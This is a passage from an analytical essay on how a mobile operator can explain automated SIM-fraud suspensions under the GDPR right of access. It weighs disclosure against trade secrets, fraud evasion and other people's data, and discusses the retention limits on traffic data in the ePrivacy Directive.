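Counterfactuals can also help fraudsters. Someone who wants to make 1,000 fraudulent calls a day and reads "fewer than 15 calls a day" needs 72 cards at 14 calls each. If the letter rounds the limit to "fewer than 10", a fraudster who takes it literally needs 112 cards, so rounding makes the fraud harder. But the most helpful explanation for the courier is that the SIM would have stayed active with the same handset all month. Rounding cannot obscure the difference between two handset changes and none, and a fraudster who keeps each card in one handset can still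 make 20 calls a day per card and needs only 50 cards.

In this case the courier and the operator want opposite things. Most authorities would probably side with the courier, since the handset changes helped cause the suspension. An operator worried about disclosing them could also reconsider using them as an input, because a signal that fraudsters can easily avoid will not stay useful for long.

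### Secrets that are already out

Refusing to explain a decision protects less than it seems to, because a fraudster with a few SIM cards can find the threshold by experiment. But the score covers a month of use, so each round of tests may take weeks, while a letter explaining the decision gives the information at once. The experiments also reveal how the model works but not what is in the courier's record, so they don't justify careless handling of reports.

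Under EU law, a trade secret must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with such information. An operator may struggle to meet that definition if anyone can find its threshold with four cards, although a court could decide that a threshold that takes weeks of testing to find is not "readily" accessible.

The case for secrecy is stronger for identity checks. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* cites research in which explanations helped attackers defeat biometric systems and systems that recognise a computer by its technical characteristics. If an operator refuses to issue a replacement SIM because the caller's voice does not match the customer's, explaining which features did not match would help an impostor imitate the customer. The real customer would gain little from those details and would be better served by a chance to show an identity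 card in a shop.

Another objection is that publishing a simple rule leaves little to keep private. Metikoš, like Rudin, argues for interpretable models when the stakes are high. Publishing a rule works well if people can avoid triggering it only by behaving properly. An operator can safely announce that it suspends customers after two unpaid bills, because anyone who wants to avoid suspension has to pay. But a fraudster who knows the fraud formula can evade it by making 39 calls a day on each card. Even when the rule is published, the letter still contains the courier's own figures, and a simple decision tree can expose someone if one of its end points describes a single customer.

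### The rights of others under Article 15(4)

Article 15(4) of the GDPR provides that the right to a copy of one's data must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. Because it mentions only the copy, the Austrian court asked whether it also limits the explanation under Article 15(1)(h). Without answering directly, the Court of Justice called the copy a "related right" and applied the same balancing of rights to explanations. Controllers should, wherever possible, choose a way of communicating that does not infringe other people's rights, and the balancing should not end in a refusal to provide any information.

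In the midwife's case, an exact figure for suspended contacts could reveal her cousin's suspension. Leaving that input out of the explanation would hide from her that the operator had used the list of people she calls. The operator could instead write that "the numbers you call regularly" raised her score, without saying why or by how much.

She could then tell the employee reviewing her case whom she calls and why, and the employee could compare her account with the records without confirming who is under suspicion. The employee would have to word questions carefully, because one such as "How well do you know your cousin?" would reveal the suspect. This approach also works badly for someone with only two regular contacts, who could work out which one is under suspicion with a single phone call.

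### Disclosure by recipient

Much of the remaining conflict disappears if the operator doesn't have to put everything into one document. Legal experts interviewed by State and colleagues saw a trade-off between the bank's interests and its client's, and the study names control mechanisms as a possible remedy. It also suggests layered explanations, which start short and add detail on request, although mainly to keep them understandable. The experts disagreed about whether an explanation helps settle the conflict of interests or might entrench it at the client's expense.

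For the suspended SIM, disclosure by recipient could look like this.

| Recipient | What they would see | What the operator would withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | The three inputs and their values, their weight in the score, what would have kept the SIM active, and how to get a review | Other subscribers' data, and the exact threshold if an authority agrees |
| Engineer | Contributions from many suspensions, the model version and the known errors | Names and phone numbers |
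| Data protection authority | The formula, the threshold, the stored record, and enough other cases to test the model | Nothing needed for the check |
| Court | Everything the parties dispute, including what the subscriber has not seen | Records unrelated to the dispute |

Removing the name protects the courier better than removing the inputs, which an engineer who knows the weights can work out from the contributions.

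The authority's access answers part of Metikoš's complaint about accuracy. The Austrian court had suggested that companies could show other people's data only to an authority or a court, which would check whether the explanation was true. The Court of Justice adopted a similar procedure for protected information, under which a judge may pass on all or part of the material to the other party, but no more than necessary. The GDPR requires the staff of data protection authorities to keep professional secrecy, so an operator has little reason to fear that fraudsters will learn its threshold this way.

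### Who would do the checking

Authorities may not have the capacity for this arrangement. Metikoš describes them as already overwhelmed and expects companies to use the procedure to "delay, delay, delay". Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a law-firm note, also predicts a further burden and questions about when and how companies should consult authorities. An operator that suspended 300 cards a day and claimed secrecy in one case in a hundred would send its authority about 1,100 files a year.

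CK's case supports the pessimists. The Austrian Federal Administrative Court ruled in her favour in October 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had given her no further information. The Court of Justice's judgment came more than five years after the Austrian ruling.

An authority could save work by examining the model once instead of every letter. All suspensions under the SIM formula share the same threshold, so the arguments for and against disclosing it hardly change from one customer to the next. The Court insisted on case-by-case balancing, but an authority may still be able to reuse its reasoning. Cases involving other people's data, such as the cousin's, would still need individual attention. Metikoš would like the AI Act's right to an explanation to give independent critics as much access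 as possible. That would add capacity for review, but more people would know the threshold.

### Records that the operator has to delete

No arrangement works if the operator no longer has the data. The courier's 20 calls a day produce about 600 call records over a month, and without them nobody can check whether the operator counted correctly. These records are traffic data, which include who called whom, when and for how long. But Article 6 of the ePrivacy Directive, the EU's law on confidentiality in electronic communications, requires operators to erase or anonymise traffic data once they no longer need them to transmit the communication.

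The exception for billing lets an operator process the necessary data until the customer can no longer challenge the bill and the operator can no longer pursue payment. The operator may therefore keep a courier's call records for a long time if the courier pays for each call. If the courier pays a flat rate, individual calls do not affect the bill, and the operator arguably has no billing reason to keep records of them. Two couriers with identical call histories could have very different chances of checking their suspensions because of their tariffs alone.

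Article 6(5) allows staff who deal with fraud, among others, to handle traffic data, but only as far as their work requires. Read literally, it governs who may use data that the operator already holds under the other paragraphs and sets no extra storage period. Article 6(6) allows competent bodies to receive traffic data to settle disputes, but it likewise does not require an operator to have kept any.

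National laws can allow more, but the Court of Justice is now considering the limits. Belgium's law of July 2022 requires operators to keep certain traffic data for four or 12 months to prevent and establish fraud, according to the questions in *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Cour constitutionnelle (Belgium)* (2025). In identified cases, operators may keep the data for as long as they need to analyse and resolve the case.

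On 3 September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, proposed that EU law precludes several of these rules. According to the Court's press release, *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), his reasons were that the law covers a very broad set of data, lets operators decide in some circumstances which data to keep and for how long, and does not require them to separate the categories. He would allow general retention under strict conditions, including a "genuinely watertight separation" that prevents anyone from combining the categories while the operator stores them. His opinion does not bind the Court, which had not ruled by 20 November.

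This condition would be a problem for the SIM formula, which combines call records with handset data. If the Court applied the condition to fraud detection as strictly as the press release suggests, an operator could keep both sets of records and still be unable to recalculate the courier's score from them.

Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, criticise the opinion from the other side. They work for digital rights groups, and a member of one is among the claimants. They stress that the Court has always treated storing data as an interference with privacy, even if nobody looks at the data, so separation would not make storage harmless. They also report the Advocate General's concern that keeping a separate dataset for each purpose increases the risk of breaches and misuse. Another dataset for explanations would add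 to that risk.

An operator could hardly justify keeping everybody's call records in case somebody later wants an explanation. According to the European Parliament's research service in *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (2025), the case law allows states to require general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data only for national security. Explaining suspensions takes far less data. If the operator suspends 20 subscribers in 1,000, it can delete the other 980 subscribers' records on the normal schedule.

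### Keeping the explanation instead of the records

For those 20, the operator could store only the explanation. The courier's report would contain the three inputs, their contributions, the score, the averages used for comparison and the model version. It would replace 600 records of who the courier called and when. Anyone with the report could repeat the calculation a year later. The same approach works for a random forest with 17 inputs, as long as the operator also keeps the forest.

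A report of a monthly total does not completely solve the problem, because it is still about an identifiable person and so is not anonymous. The Directive's text does not settle whether a total derived from traffic data remains traffic data under Article 6 or is subject only to the GDPR's general limits on storage. The first reading would make even the report hard to keep. The second seems more sensible, since the total no longer shows any individual call.

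The report also proves only that the operator did the arithmetic correctly. The midwife's complaint was that the system had counted calls she merely forwarded, and nobody can tell from "20 calls a day" whether it had. The right of access exists partly to let people check whether their data are correct, so deleting the call list on the day of the suspension would undermine that right.

The operator could send the midwife the list of counted calls along with the explanation and delete its own copy after a fixed period, perhaps two months, unless she disputes the suspension. She dialled the numbers herself, so the list would tell her little about other people. The operator could also keep a checksum, a short code calculated from the list that no longer matches if anyone alters an entry. It would still need a legal basis for keeping the list for two months, and on a flat-rate tariff that might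 require a clear national law. On a family contract, the list should go to the person who made the calls, but the operator may not know who that is.
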